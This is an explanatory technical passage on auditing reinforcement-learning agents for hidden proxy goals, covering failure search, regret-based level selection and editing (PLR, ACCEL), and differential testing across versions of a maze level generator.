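A search that counts only failures may find the same failure repeatedly. Biagiola and Tonella measured this by clustering the agents' trajectories on failing levels and calculating how evenly each method's failures were spread over the clusters, from 0% (all in one cluster) to 100% (spread evenly). In driving, the genetic algorithm found 42 failures but scored only 13%, while hill climbing found 11 and scored 87%. Hill climbing's failures may therefore be more useful to a team that wants to know how many different things are wrong with its agent.

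The search can also produce variety by keeping an archive. The program divides the possible levels into a grid of cells according to a few measured properties and keeps only the best level found for each cell. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) sorted mazes by the number of wall cells, from 0 to 256, and by the average length of the agent's path, where the maximum of 648 meant that the agent never reached the goal. They ranked solvable mazes above unsolvable ones. The finished archive is meant to hold many kinds of mazes, from those the agent solves quickly to those it can't solve.

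Bhatt and colleagues also used a surrogate model to save time. Their model predicts how often the agent will visit each square of a new maze, then uses that prediction to estimate the length of the agent's path. The program fills a provisional archive using these predictions, runs the agent on a sample of the mazes in it, and adds the ones that do well to the real archive. It then retrains the model on the new results and repeats the process. The method produced more diverse collections than earlier archive methods, both for mazes and for levels of a Mario game played by a planning program.

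However, someone has to choose the axes. If the team with the farthest-cell maze searched its generator's range with the same two axes, it would get an archive of sparse and dense mazes with short and long paths, all with the marker in the farthest cell. If one axis instead recorded the marker's distance from the start as a percentage of the greatest distance in that maze, every maze would be at 100%, and the archive's empty cells would make the regularity obvious. But a team that thought of this axis could have tested the feature directly, without a search.

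### When to stop

A search for a single example can end at the first failure, as in Uesato and colleagues' experiments. Biagiola and Tonella gave the program a fixed time for each level, 5 seconds for parking and walking and 30 for driving, because in preliminary runs the predicted chance of failure had stopped improving by then. Bhatt and colleagues limited the number of mazes they ran the agent on.

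A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. If an agent passes 30,000 random levels without a failure, a team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 10,000. A search alone provides no such bound, because it doesn't sample levels at random and may have missed levels on which the agent fails.

Similarly, a search that finds many failures doesn't directly show how common they are. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this with importance weights. Their program chooses levels at random but favours those with a high predicted chance of failure, and it keeps track of how much it favours each one:

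estimated failure rate = average over tested levels of (P_generator / P_search) × c

P_generator and P_search are the probabilities that the generator and the search produce the level, and c is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. If the search picks a level 50 times as often as the generator would, a failure on that level counts as one fiftieth of a failure. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, this method needed 750 episodes for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

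The estimate is correct on average as long as every level on which the agent might fail has some chance of being selected, but a limited test may still miss failures to which the predictor assigns a very low probability. The estimate covers only the generator's own levels, so it doesn't include failures that a proxy goal would cause on other levels.

### Testing the hardest levels first

Searches that follow the reward have another problem when the agent is good. In Cart Pole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and gets the same return every time it succeeds, so the return doesn't distinguish a narrow success from an easy one. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) use what people know about the task's difficulty instead of the reward.

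In Prior Random Testing, a person first names the value of each parameter that should be hardest for the agent. For Cart Pole, these are the extreme starting positions, angles and speeds. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the hardest start is at the bottom of the valley with no speed. The program then spreads its tests evenly but begins with the hard values. If a parameter runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests were at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test would be at about 1, the point farthest from any earlier test, and the one after that at about 0.5. This spacing reaches the extremes early. If the hardest values are in the middle, as in Mountain Car, a simple formula swaps the middle of the range with the ends so that they are also tested early.

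Lin and colleagues tested agents that failed on 56 to 226 of 100,000 random levels. They counted how many levels each method needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 runs. One of the methods was MDPFuzz, an earlier method that uses the reward to decide which levels to modify.

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 |
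| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid walking | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

(MDPFuzz also started with 2,000 levels that the agent had passed. In the humanoid task, the researchers switched off part of the method because it was too slow.)

Using the reward was counterproductive in Cart Pole, where MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many levels as random testing. It helped a lot in Mountain Car, because levels with low returns surrounded the failures. Most failures there were slightly to one side of the spot the difficulty estimate predicted, and Prior Random Testing needed more than four times as many levels as MDPFuzz. For the humanoid, the advantage over two other reward-guided methods was small enough to be due to chance.

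Ordering tests this way saves a lot of time if the failures come from difficulty. But someone has to name the parameters and their hard values, so the method, much like an audit of named features, can miss what no one thought to name. For a proxy goal, it may even run the revealing tests last. A maze with the marker two steps from the start is about as easy as a maze can be, so it would be tested late, yet the farthest-cell agent would walk past the marker. Lin and colleagues recognise that an agent can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, so their method also spreads its tests evenly. In the maze, this would help only if the marker's position were one of the parameters.

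### From a failing level to a regularity

A level found by search has many properties that might have caused the agent to fail. The simple mazes that Ruderman and colleagues found are more informative than most such levels, because difficulty is unlikely to explain the failures. Kohli and colleagues add that the agent still struggled in these mazes after the researchers removed many of the walls, so those walls can't have been essential to the failures.

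The failures carried over between architectures, which also suggests that their cause lies outside any one network, perhaps in the levels on which the agents trained. But agents can also fail in the same places because those places are hard. For each of three tasks, Lin and colleagues trained agents with several learning algorithms and found that failures clustered in similar regions, which matched the regions people expected to be difficult. Shared failures are therefore better evidence of a regularity when the levels are easy.

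In the farthest-cell maze, a search over seeds could help if the regularity had exceptions. If the old branch of code misplaces one marker in 10,000, there are about 200 ordinary failures for every misplaced marker, so a search for failures alone would return almost only ordinary ones. Searching for high regret would favour levels where the misplaced marker is close to the start. An archive with an axis for how long the agent stands still before time runs out would separate the levels with misplaced markers from the mazes where the agent is still wandering. That axis describes the agent's behaviour, so the team could choose it without suspecting anything about where the generator puts the marker.

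If the regularity is perfect, neither regret nor an archive helps, because every maze the search returns will have the marker in the farthest cell. A search for failures will return longer and longer mazes with more and more junctions, because the agent gets lost in them. A search for regret may return somewhat shorter mazes in which the agent still takes a wrong turn.

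## Searching beyond what the generator can produce

No maze in the generator's range can expose the farthest-cell agent, and the definitions in Abdel Sadek and colleagues show exactly why. Write V_true(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ under the intended goal, and V_proxy(π, θ) for the return it would get if the proxy goal earned the reward instead. A level is non-distinguishing if

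every π that maximizes V_proxy(π, θ) also maximizes V_true(π, θ)

If every level in the range meets this condition, an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly earns the highest possible true return on every level, so its regret is always zero. No test that scores it by true return can then distinguish it from an agent with the intended goal. A real agent makes mistakes, but an equally skilled agent with the intended goal would presumably make much the same ones.

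Such a test therefore needs levels that the generator can't produce. Biagiola and Tonella's objection to such levels is fair if the aim is to predict how an agent will perform on the generator's own levels, but a search for a perfect regularity requires them.

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C. This definition is broad because one such policy is enough. For example, if walls cut a mouse off from the corner it is heading for, all routes are equally good under the proxy goal, including those that lead to the cheese. The level counts as distinguishing even though a particular mouse might still run into the cheese.

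### Average return and worst-case regret

Ordinary training looks for a policy with a high average return on the training levels, but it falls short of the best one by some amount ε, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. α is the distinguishing share in training, and β is the share in deployment. The paper's first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the best training average pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than β × C of the true return there.

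The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level. It loses nothing on the non-distinguishing training levels and at most 1 on each of the others:

loss in training ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε

loss in deployment > β × C

With α = 1%, this policy could lose at most 0.01 in training. If 90% of deployment levels were distinguishing with C = 0.5, it would lose more than 0.45 there. The theorem shows that such a policy can score nearly perfectly in training, but not that training will produce it.

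The second theorem concerns a different objective, minimax expected regret, which looks for the policy whose regret is lowest on the mixture of levels that is worst for it:

minimize over π: the maximum over level mixtures Λ of regret(π, Λ)

If the agent can see the whole level, some policy acts optimally on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. This rules out a mouse that ignores the cheese, because it would have high regret on a mixture of mazes with the cheese away from the corner. If the search for the worst mixture can underestimate the maximum regret by up to η, the bound rises to ε + η.

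However, the maximum covers only the levels the search is allowed to use. If those are just the levels the generator can produce, and all of them are non-distinguishing, the farthest-cell agent can satisfy the guarantee perfectly.

### Random levels, replay and editing

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in mazes of 13 by 13 cells.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese normally lies in the top left corner, and a distinguishing level has it elsewhere.
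- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese normally lies on a dish, and a distinguishing level separates them.
- In Keys and Chests, a mouse spends one key to open each chest, and only chests earn reward. Levels normally have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

The researchers also tried α values of 0% and 100% for comparison. They trained agents in three ways and tested them on 256 distinguishing levels.

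Ordinary training draws new random levels in every round. Prioritized level replay (PLR) instead keeps a store of levels, here 4,096. In some rounds, the program draws new levels from the generator, runs the agent on them without training it, and estimates the agent's regret on each one. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates and discards the rest. In the other rounds, the agent trains on levels from the store.

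*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, a method that adds editing. After the agent trains on a stored level, the program makes a few random changes to it, runs the agent on the result and stores the new level if its estimated regret is high. This assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so that one high-regret level leads to many others. The original purpose was to make levels harder as the agent improved. In one experiment, the program began with empty rooms, then added or removed blocks and moved the goal.

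In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the edits so that an edit to a cheese game could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but could not move the cheese or the dish. Editing could therefore make many variations of a distinguishing level already in the store, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

They also estimated regret in two ways. One estimate subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return it has achieved there. The other calculates the best possible return exactly, using shortest paths through the maze.

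| Training method | Regret estimate | Result on distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | None | Proxy goal persists until α is about 10% in Corner and Keys, 1% in Dish |
| PLR | Best return so far | Correct goal in Corner at 1%; least robust combination overall |
| PLR | Exact | Correct goal in Corner at 1% |
| ACCEL | Best return so far | Correct goal in Corner at 1%; worse than random levels in Keys |
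| ACCEL | Exact | Correct goal in all three games at every α above zero, down to 0.001% |

The last result is striking because so few distinguishing levels were involved. By a rough count from the published settings, a run in one of the cheese games drew about 1.6 million levels from the generator, of which about 16 would be distinguishing at α = 0.001%. Random training would draw about as many but use each only once, whereas ACCEL could keep the distinguishing levels and fill its store with variations of them.

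In Cheese on a Dish, extending random training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion gradually corrected agents at α = 0.1%. Agents trained at lower shares still did worse than most of the replay and editing methods had done after 200 million steps.

The thresholds also depend on how prominent the cue is. The researchers repeated the dish's position six times in the agent's input to encourage it to follow the dish. When the input included the position only once, even agents trained on random levels were fairly robust at small α. Extra copies made random training much worse but hardly affected the methods that select levels by regret.

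### When the generator makes no exceptions

At α = 0, PLR cannot help because every level it stores came from the generator. PLR can give the agent more practice on mazes where the agent gets lost, but none of those mazes penalizes pursuing the proxy goal. ACCEL with the restricted edits has the same problem.

In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four ways of editing levels, each making a sequence of 12 small changes. For Cheese in the Corner, the four methods differ in what happens to the cheese.

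| Edit rule | What happens to the cheese | Can it create distinguishing levels at α = 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | It stays where it is | No |
| Reset | The last change puts it in a random cell with probability α, otherwise in the corner | No |
| Occasional reset | Each change has a 1 in 12 chance of being a reset | No |
| Move freely | The last change always puts it in a random cell | Yes |

When edits could move the cheese freely, the store filled with distinguishing levels at every value of α, with either regret estimate. ACCEL could then prevent goal misgeneralization even at α = 0. In Keys and Chests, the corresponding edit chose between many keys and many chests with equal probability, so about half of the edited levels were distinguishing.

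When the generator made rare exceptions, agents learned the intended goal better with the keep rule than with the reset rule. At α = 0.1%, an edit under the reset rule returns the cheese to the corner 99.9% of the time, so editing a distinguishing level nearly always spoils it. Occasional resets, which leave the cheese alone in about 35% of edits, gave results between those of the other two rules.

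The success at α = 0 is weaker evidence that the search can discover regularities, because the researchers had planted this one themselves and knew that moving the cheese would break it. They showed that a search can find and use distinguishing levels once its edits can make them, but not that a team that had never noticed the regularity would include the right edit.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

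In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than random training when it used the best return so far to estimate how much return the agent was missing. That estimate depends on the agent having done well on a level at least once. An agent that hoards keys rarely gets a high return by luck on levels with only three chests, so the estimate may never show how much it is missing.

As an invented example, suppose the best possible return on such a level is 2.9, but the agent has never earned more than 1.0 and averages 0.9. The level's true regret is 2.0, but the estimate is 0.1. On an ordinary level, the agent might average 2.0 and have once earned 2.8. The estimate there is 0.8, so the program keeps the ordinary level. Editing then makes more levels like it. The researchers suspect that this is why the biased estimate misled ACCEL even more than PLR. With exact regret, ACCEL worked in this game too.

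*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that practical methods must use substitutes for exact regret in complex environments. Parker-Holder and colleagues used one such substitute, positive value loss, for ACCEL. It compares an episode's outcomes with the agent's own predictions of reward and counts only those that are better than predicted.

This could give a low score to a level that exposes a proxy goal, because an agent that confidently walks to the farthest cell and gets nothing does worse than it predicted. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels. They propose one based on negative advantage, which is roughly how much worse an action turns out than the agent predicted. It outperformed existing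 approximations in their experiments, but these concerned difficult levels in general, not proxy goals.

Some newer methods favour levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably, because it can learn most from those. That may be sensible for training, but an agent with a firm proxy goal could fail every time on a level that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, and the method would then skip that level as too hard.

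Another option is to compare the agent with a second one. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies PAIRED, a method in which a third network designs levels where the second agent does well and the first does badly. In a car-racing game, the design network produced increasingly simple tracks. After five million steps, the first agent still could not drive simple round tracks that the second found easy. This was a training failure, but a very easy level on which only one of two agents fails would be useful to an auditor.

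### From training to auditing

PLR and ACCEL are training methods, so the agent changes during the search. If they work, they correct the proxy goal, possibly before anyone notices it. A team that wants to audit a finished agent can keep the selection and editing but leave out the training. The team starts with a sample of generated levels, edits them, runs the agent on the results, and keeps editing the levels with the highest regret.

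An audit needs less from the search than training does. One clear distinguishing level can expose a proxy goal, whereas training needs enough of them to change the agent's behavior. The agent also stays the same during an audit, so earlier regret estimates don't go out of date.

The best return so far is nearly useless for estimating a finished agent's regret. During training, the agent tries different things and occasionally stumbles on a better result. A finished agent that always chooses the same action in the same situation gets the same return each time it plays a fixed maze, so its best return equals its average and its estimated regret is zero. An auditor therefore needs a return to compare against, from a solver, a planning program or other agents that don't share the proxy goal.

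A solver's shortest path can also be too high a standard. If the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, it has to search for the marker, and even a perfect searcher will sometimes try the wrong corridor first. Those extra steps count as regret when compared with the shortest path. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in training. Once the agent's worst regret is as low as it can be, the program selects only levels on which no further reduction is possible. An audit could similarly return mazes in which the marker is merely in an unlucky place.

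The reasoning behind the second theorem also applies to a finished agent. If its regret is at most ε on every level in some enlarged set, its average loss is at most ε on any mixture of those levels. But a search that finds no level with regret above ε can't guarantee this, since it may have missed one.

With small mazes, a team can try every position instead of searching. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their trained agents this way, fixing the walls and the mouse's starting point, putting the cheese in each of 122 cells, and recording the average return for each. Agents became robust to more positions as α rose or the training method improved, but some still did poorly in some positions. The same procedure would immediately expose the farthest-cell agent, because it would reach the marker only when the marker was in the farthest cell or on the agent's route there.

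### Editing the farthest-cell maze

A seemingly unimportant programming decision can affect whether a search finds the farthest-cell rule. Suppose the team uses an edit operator that removes a wall. The easiest way to program it is to change the corridor plan and let the rest of the generator's code finish the level. That code searches outward from the start again and puts the marker in the new farthest cell, so every edited maze follows the rule, however many walls the operator removes.

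With this choice, each edit restores the regularity, as it does under the reset rule at α = 0. The choice is tempting because the generator's code also ensures that the marker is reachable.

An operator that moves the marker in the finished level would break the rule. Suppose a maze has 100 open cells, and a single shortest route of 40 steps leads from the start to the farthest cell. A random move can put the marker in any of the 99 cells other than the start. The agent would still collect the reward in 40 of them, which are the farthest cell and the 39 on the way there. If the marker were in any of the other 59, the agent would walk to the farthest cell and stay there until time ran out, so about 60% of single moves would expose the proxy goal.

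The team could also discover the rule without moving the marker, by removing a wall from the finished maze. The gap may create a shortcut. The marker might then be 12 steps from the start, while another cell, 33 steps away, is now the farthest. If the marker is not on the route to that cell, the agent ignores it and earns nothing. Moving the starting point can have the same effect, because it also changes which cell is farthest.

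However, this depends on the regularity. Removing walls would never reveal that the cheese is always in the corner, because the corner stays in the same place. A team that doesn't know what it is looking for is therefore better off editing the finished level without running any of the generator's placement code afterwards.

The code that restores the rule is still useful as a control. The team can remove the same wall from two copies of the level, leaving the marker where it was in the first and having the generator place it again in the second. If the agent succeeds only in the second copy, the unfamiliar wall layout is unlikely to explain its failure in the first.

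### Solvability, reward and relevance

Nothing ensures that a level outside the generator's range makes sense. Even before any editing, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of the ordinary levels in Cheese in the Corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried searching for levels with low return instead of high regret. For most values of α, impossible levels then made up about 80% of the store, and the agents trained on them did badly even on ordinary levels. The regret-based methods quickly discarded impossible levels.

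A solver that checks edited levels must use the game's exact rules. In Cheese on a Dish, touching the dish ends the episode, so when the dish and the cheese are apart, the solver must treat the dish as an obstacle. Otherwise, it will count routes on which the episode ends before the mouse reaches the cheese.

The reward also has to be correct on the edited level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward for the intended goal is reliable on distinguishing levels, but they acknowledge that it may be wrong in unusual cases. In the farthest-cell maze, for example, the reward code might check whether the agent has reached the position the generator stored for the marker. If an edit moves the green marker on the screen but doesn't update the stored position, an agent that ignores the marker still gets the full reward. Its measured regret is then zero, so the search discards a level that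 should have exposed this behavior.

The designers may not always know what the right reward would be. If an edit adds a second marker, for example, they may never have considered whether the agent should go to the nearer one, visit both, or be free to do either. They have to decide what they intended before they can call the agent's behaviour a failure.

An edited level should also bear some resemblance to the levels an agent will meet in deployment. An agent may fail in a maze with half its walls missing only because it has never seen one like it. To rule out general incompetence, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored each agent on the proxy goal. Agents that no longer got the cheese on distinguishing levels still reached the corner or the dish. This check is convincing, but it only works if someone has already identified the proxy goal.

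How much a failure matters depends on how often levels like the one that caused it will occur in use. If the agent will only work on mazes with the marker in the farthest cell, the proxy goal does no harm. But an unrealistic level can still reveal what the agent has learned, and the team can then ask whether the same goal would cause trouble in more likely levels.

### Edit operators as a list

The search can vary only what its edit operators change. If the team's operators change walls, starting points and marker positions, the search will never find a regularity in the marker's colour or the length of an episode unless someone thinks to add operators for those.

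The list of operators can be much shorter than a list of suspicious features, though. An operator that moves the marker can break any rule connecting the marker's position to something else in the maze, such as the corner, the farthest cell, a dead end or the nearest wall. The team only needs to realize that the marker could be somewhere else, which is easier than guessing the rule that placed it.

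One operator can also break a regularity that depends on a combination of features. In the earlier example, where the goal is on the left if the walls and floor have the same colour, changing only the colour of the walls is enough to break the regularity. The team doesn't have to suspect that this combination matters, but it does need an operator that changes colour.

To depend less on human choices, the team could let the program change any value in the finished level's file. This would cover features nobody had considered, but it would produce many invalid levels and still miss anything outside the file, such as the time limit or an opponent's behaviour in the game's code.

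Parker-Holder and colleagues mention another possibility, which is to edit the compressed description of a level inside a generative model, a network that has learned to produce levels. Small changes to that description may give more natural levels than random changes to individual cells. But a model trained on the farthest-cell generator's mazes may well have learned to put the marker in the farthest cell too.

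## Comparing versions of the generator

Edit operators vary only what someone thought to vary, but programmers also change level generators for reasons unrelated to testing, such as fixing bugs, speeding up slow code or adding variety. Any such change may accidentally break a hidden regularity. A team can use these breaks to find the regularities through differential testing, which runs two versions of a system on comparable inputs and treats a difference in outcome as a sign of a fault.

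The team runs the same trained agent, without further training, on levels from the old and new generators and compares its success rates. A drop on the new levels suggests that the change removed something the agent relied on, and the team doesn't have to identify that feature beforehand. The old generator serves as the oracle (the standard for deciding whether a result counts as a failure), so the team doesn't need to know in advance what score the agent should get on the new levels.

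In an audit, the difference between results from before and after a change to an environment is useful, though researchers have usually regarded such changes as a nuisance. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper that introduced a widely used library of environments, requires a new version number for every change because results from before and after it would not be comparable. That rule is sensible for ranking learning algorithms.

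### A second version of the maze

Suppose the team with the farthest-cell maze decides that its levels have too many dead ends. In version 2, the generator still puts the marker in the farthest cell and then opens a few extra walls. The programmer only wants to add loops, but the openings also create shortcuts, so in 40% of levels some other cell is now farther from the start than the marker.

The agent walks to the farthest cell, as always. Where the marker is there, it succeeds 98% of the time. On the other levels it succeeds 30% of the time, mostly because the marker happens to lie on its route. Its overall success rate is

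0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.708

The team knows nothing about the two kinds of level and sees only a fall from 98% to about 71%. Extra openings should, if anything, make a maze easier, so the fall is hard to ignore. The team would not have seen it by generating three million new levels from version 1.

### Whether version 2 is merely harder

A new version can also lower the score by being more difficult. To check this, the team trains another agent from scratch on version 2 and tests both agents on both versions. The results might look like this:

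| | Version 1 levels | Version 2 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on version 1 | 98% | 71% |
| Agent trained on version 2 | 97% | 97% |

The new agent does well on version 2, so the levels can't be too hard for an agent of this kind. If they were, its score there would be low as well, perhaps 72%. The team can express this as a single number by subtracting the new agent's drop from the old agent's:

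(98 − 71) − (97 − 97) = 27 points

With a merely harder generator, the result would be about (98 − 71) − (97 − 72) = 2 points. (The new agent probably learns to follow the marker, since going to the farthest cell fails on about 28% of version 2's levels.)

The results in the table might also arise because loops confuse an agent that has never encountered one. As with edited levels, the control is to place the marker last, in this case using a variant of version 2 that opens the walls first. If the old agent scores 98% on that variant, the loops aren't the problem.

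The bottom left cell can reveal a regularity that the new version introduced, rather than one it broke. For example, the new version may draw a torch beside every marker. The old agent never learned to look for torches, so it does as well as before. The new agent may have learned to follow them, and would then do badly on version 1, where there are none.

Retraining on version 2 and comparing the final scores would raise no alarm in the maze example, where the scores are 98% and 97%. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, found that retraining hides other changes too. They corrupted the data passing between a simulated environment and the learning program, for instance by replacing an observation with zeros, and trained agents on the result. Unless the fault affected every value it could reach, a comparison with ten fault-free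 training runs caught at most 21% of the faulty runs. Many of the faults changed the final score about as much as a different random seed did. Comparing the environment's records with the learning program's, step by step, caught the fault in all 585 runs where they tried it. These faults didn't involve level design, but variation between training runs would also obscure a small change in a maze generator.

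In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) filled in a two-by-two table of training version against test version for each of five environments, to show that fast versions written by a coding program were equivalent to the reference versions. In a Pokémon battle game, agents trained on the original won 31.3% of games against a simple opponent on either version, and agents trained on the rewrite won 40.6% on either. Testing each group only on the version it was trained on would have made a difference between the agents look like a difference between the games.

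Karten and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which pass only if the data show that a difference is smaller than a chosen margin. A team that finds no drop should do the same, since an ordinary test on few levels can easily miss a real drop. In a simulated running task, agents trained on the rewrite averaged 1,026 points on it and 1,133 on the reference version. The researchers report equivalence within 100 points, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of 107. They also point out that a better agent reaches situations a weaker one never does, so a difference between versions may show up only after further training.

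### How many levels to run

For a success rate that falls from p₁ to p₂, the approximate number of levels needed from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). Detecting a fall from 98% to 93% takes about 270 levels per version. The fall to 71% in the example would take about 25, and a fall from 98% to 97% would take about 3,800.

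These figures also indicate how often a change has to break the regularity for a test to detect it. In the maze, the agent scores 98 − 30 = 68 percentage points lower on average when the marker is displaced. A test with 270 levels per version can therefore reliably detect a change that displaces the marker in about 7% of levels. A bug fix that displaces it in one level in a thousand would lower the overall score by less than a tenth of a point.

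Pairing the levels can reduce these numbers. If both versions produce the same maze except for the changed step, the team can compare the agent's results on the two copies. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, explain the benefit for computer models of epidemics. If X and Y are the outcomes of two runs, then

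variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

The more strongly the paired outcomes are correlated, the less noise there is in their difference. Suppose the maze agent solves only the old copy in 5.5% of pairs and only the new copy in 0.5%. The solve rate again falls by five points, but the team needs about 180 pairs instead of 270 levels per version.

The saving is modest because an agent that nearly always succeeds produces little noise. For a mediocre agent whose success rate falls from 70% to 65%, the unpaired test needs about 1,370 levels per version. The paired test still needs only 180 pairs if the disagreement rate is the same, because the many levels the agent fails in both versions cancel out. Pairing also gives the team individual mazes that the agent could solve before the generator changed but not after, and these are much easier to study than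 a difference between two averages.

### Why equal seeds stop matching

Running both versions with the same seeds is the obvious way to pair levels, but it often fails. Most generators take all their random numbers from a single stream, in order. If a programmer adds one random choice near the beginning, every later choice gets a different number. Suppose the stream begins 7, 3, 9, 2:

| Random number | Use in version 1 | Use in version 2 |
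|---|---|---|
| 7 | Size of the maze | Size of the maze |
| 3 | Column of the start | Number of extra openings |
| 9 | Row of the start | Column of the start |
| 2 | Colour of the walls | Row of the start |

Both versions use the same seed, but the agent starts in a different place in each, and the levels have little in common from then on. Klein and colleagues describe the same problem in epidemic models. A vaccine that can only reduce disease may appear to increase it, because adding the vaccine changes which random numbers the simulation uses to determine what happens to everyone else.

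Their solution is to give each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers. The program converts the decision's name into a number and adds it to the common seed. "Position of the start" then gets the same random numbers in both versions, however many other decisions the programmer adds. The number of draws within one decision can also change, so each simulated person has a fixed place in the list of draws, and an extra person doesn't shift anyone else's. A maze generator could do this with cells, by drawing a number for every cell in the grid and looking it up by coordinates. In some of their applications, their method reduced the number of runs needed by more than a factor of ten.

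A team whose generator uses a single stream has to rewrite both the old version and the new one. The rewritten version 1 will produce different mazes from the same seeds, though they should be of the same kinds, so the team should check that the agent still solves 98% of them. When the new version only adds a final step, as in the example, it is simpler to save finished levels from version 1 and apply the step to copies of them.

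### Tracing the drop to a change in the code

Two releases of a generator may differ by dozens of code changes. Programmers find the one that caused a difference in the levels by bisection. They test the version halfway between the releases, then repeat this in whichever half contains the responsible change. With 64 changes, six rounds are enough.

Each round has to be reliable, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. Testing 25 levels would usually reveal a fall to 71%, but that is too few to rely on in every round. With 100 levels per round, an agent with a true success rate of 98% will almost never solve 88 or fewer, and one with a true rate of 71% will almost never solve more than 88. The whole search takes 600 episodes and no retraining.

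Bisection assumes that every intermediate version runs and that a single change caused the drop. If two changes break the regularity only in combination, it will find whichever came later. It can also identify a change that merely made the levels harder, so the team should repeat the two-by-two comparison for the versions just before and after the change.

In the maze, bisection leads the team to the few lines that open walls after the marker is in place. The team still won't know that the agent goes to the farthest cell, but they only have to find what was true of the marker before those lines ran and isn't always true afterwards.

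A team could also train a classifier to predict which version a level came from. If it is right on clearly more than half of a balanced set of new levels, the versions differ in some way. In the example, it would probably be right nearly every time just by counting walls, so the team would learn nothing about the marker. The classifier can use any difference between the versions, whereas the agent's score depends on differences that affect its behaviour.

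Training a classifier to tell two versions apart becomes more useful when the team removes the obvious differences first. The variant that opens walls before placing the marker has the same loops as version 2, so only the marker's position can distinguish the two. The marker is in the farthest cell in all of one version's levels and 60% of the other's, so even the best possible classifier would be right only 70% of the time on a balanced set. To reach 70%, it would have to learn to compare path lengths.

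Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, tested a classifier on 15 faults they had put into physics simulators. It detected 12 using independently recorded runs, but also raised a false alarm when only the random seed had changed. A simple comparison of paired runs detected all 15 and raised no false alarms on two fault-free comparisons. The classifier produced a single number for the entire system, so it didn't show what had gone wrong.

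### Simplified Atari games

Experiments on modified Atari games show how strongly a fixed agent can react to a small change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tests agents that were trained only on the original games. It uses 32 variations of 17 games, and many of the variations are easier than the originals.

In Freeway, agents that had learned to guide a chicken across a busy road failed when there were no moving cars. In Pong, agents missed the ball even though the opponent was easier to beat. Every kind of agent did significantly worse over the whole set of variations, although agents trained with the IMPALA algorithm still scored above human level on average. Agents that worked with a list of the objects on the screen had the smallest drop in performance, about 20% overall.

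The researchers also had 128 people play 15 of the games and one variation of each, and people coped with the changes. This takes the place of the second agent in the two-by-two table, but it is weaker evidence. It shows only that the changed games aren't hard for people, who already know a good deal about roads and parked cars. None of the agents trained on the variations, so we don't know whether the same learning algorithm could master them.

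That experiment can now be run quickly. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, and an agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour. The rewritten games also allow changes that the earlier software couldn't make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions the original program doesn't keep in memory.

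All these variations are deliberate edits, so they don't show that ordinary changes to a generator would reveal an unsuspected regularity. But they suggest that when a change happens to remove something an agent relies on, the agent's performance can drop a lot.

### What exists for real versions

No published study appears to have run a trained agent on successive versions of a level generator to look for hidden regularities. In the closest work, *Regression testing of massively multiplayer online role-playing games* (2020), Wu, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for differences in behaviour between versions of a game, but they wanted to find bugs, not to learn what an agent had been relying on.

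Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared 350 pairs of releases across 11 simulated environments. They gave both releases in each pair the same starting states and the same actions, without any trained agent, and compared the resulting motion. They found no evidence that the physics had changed in any pair. The results for 275 pairs were identical to the last bit.

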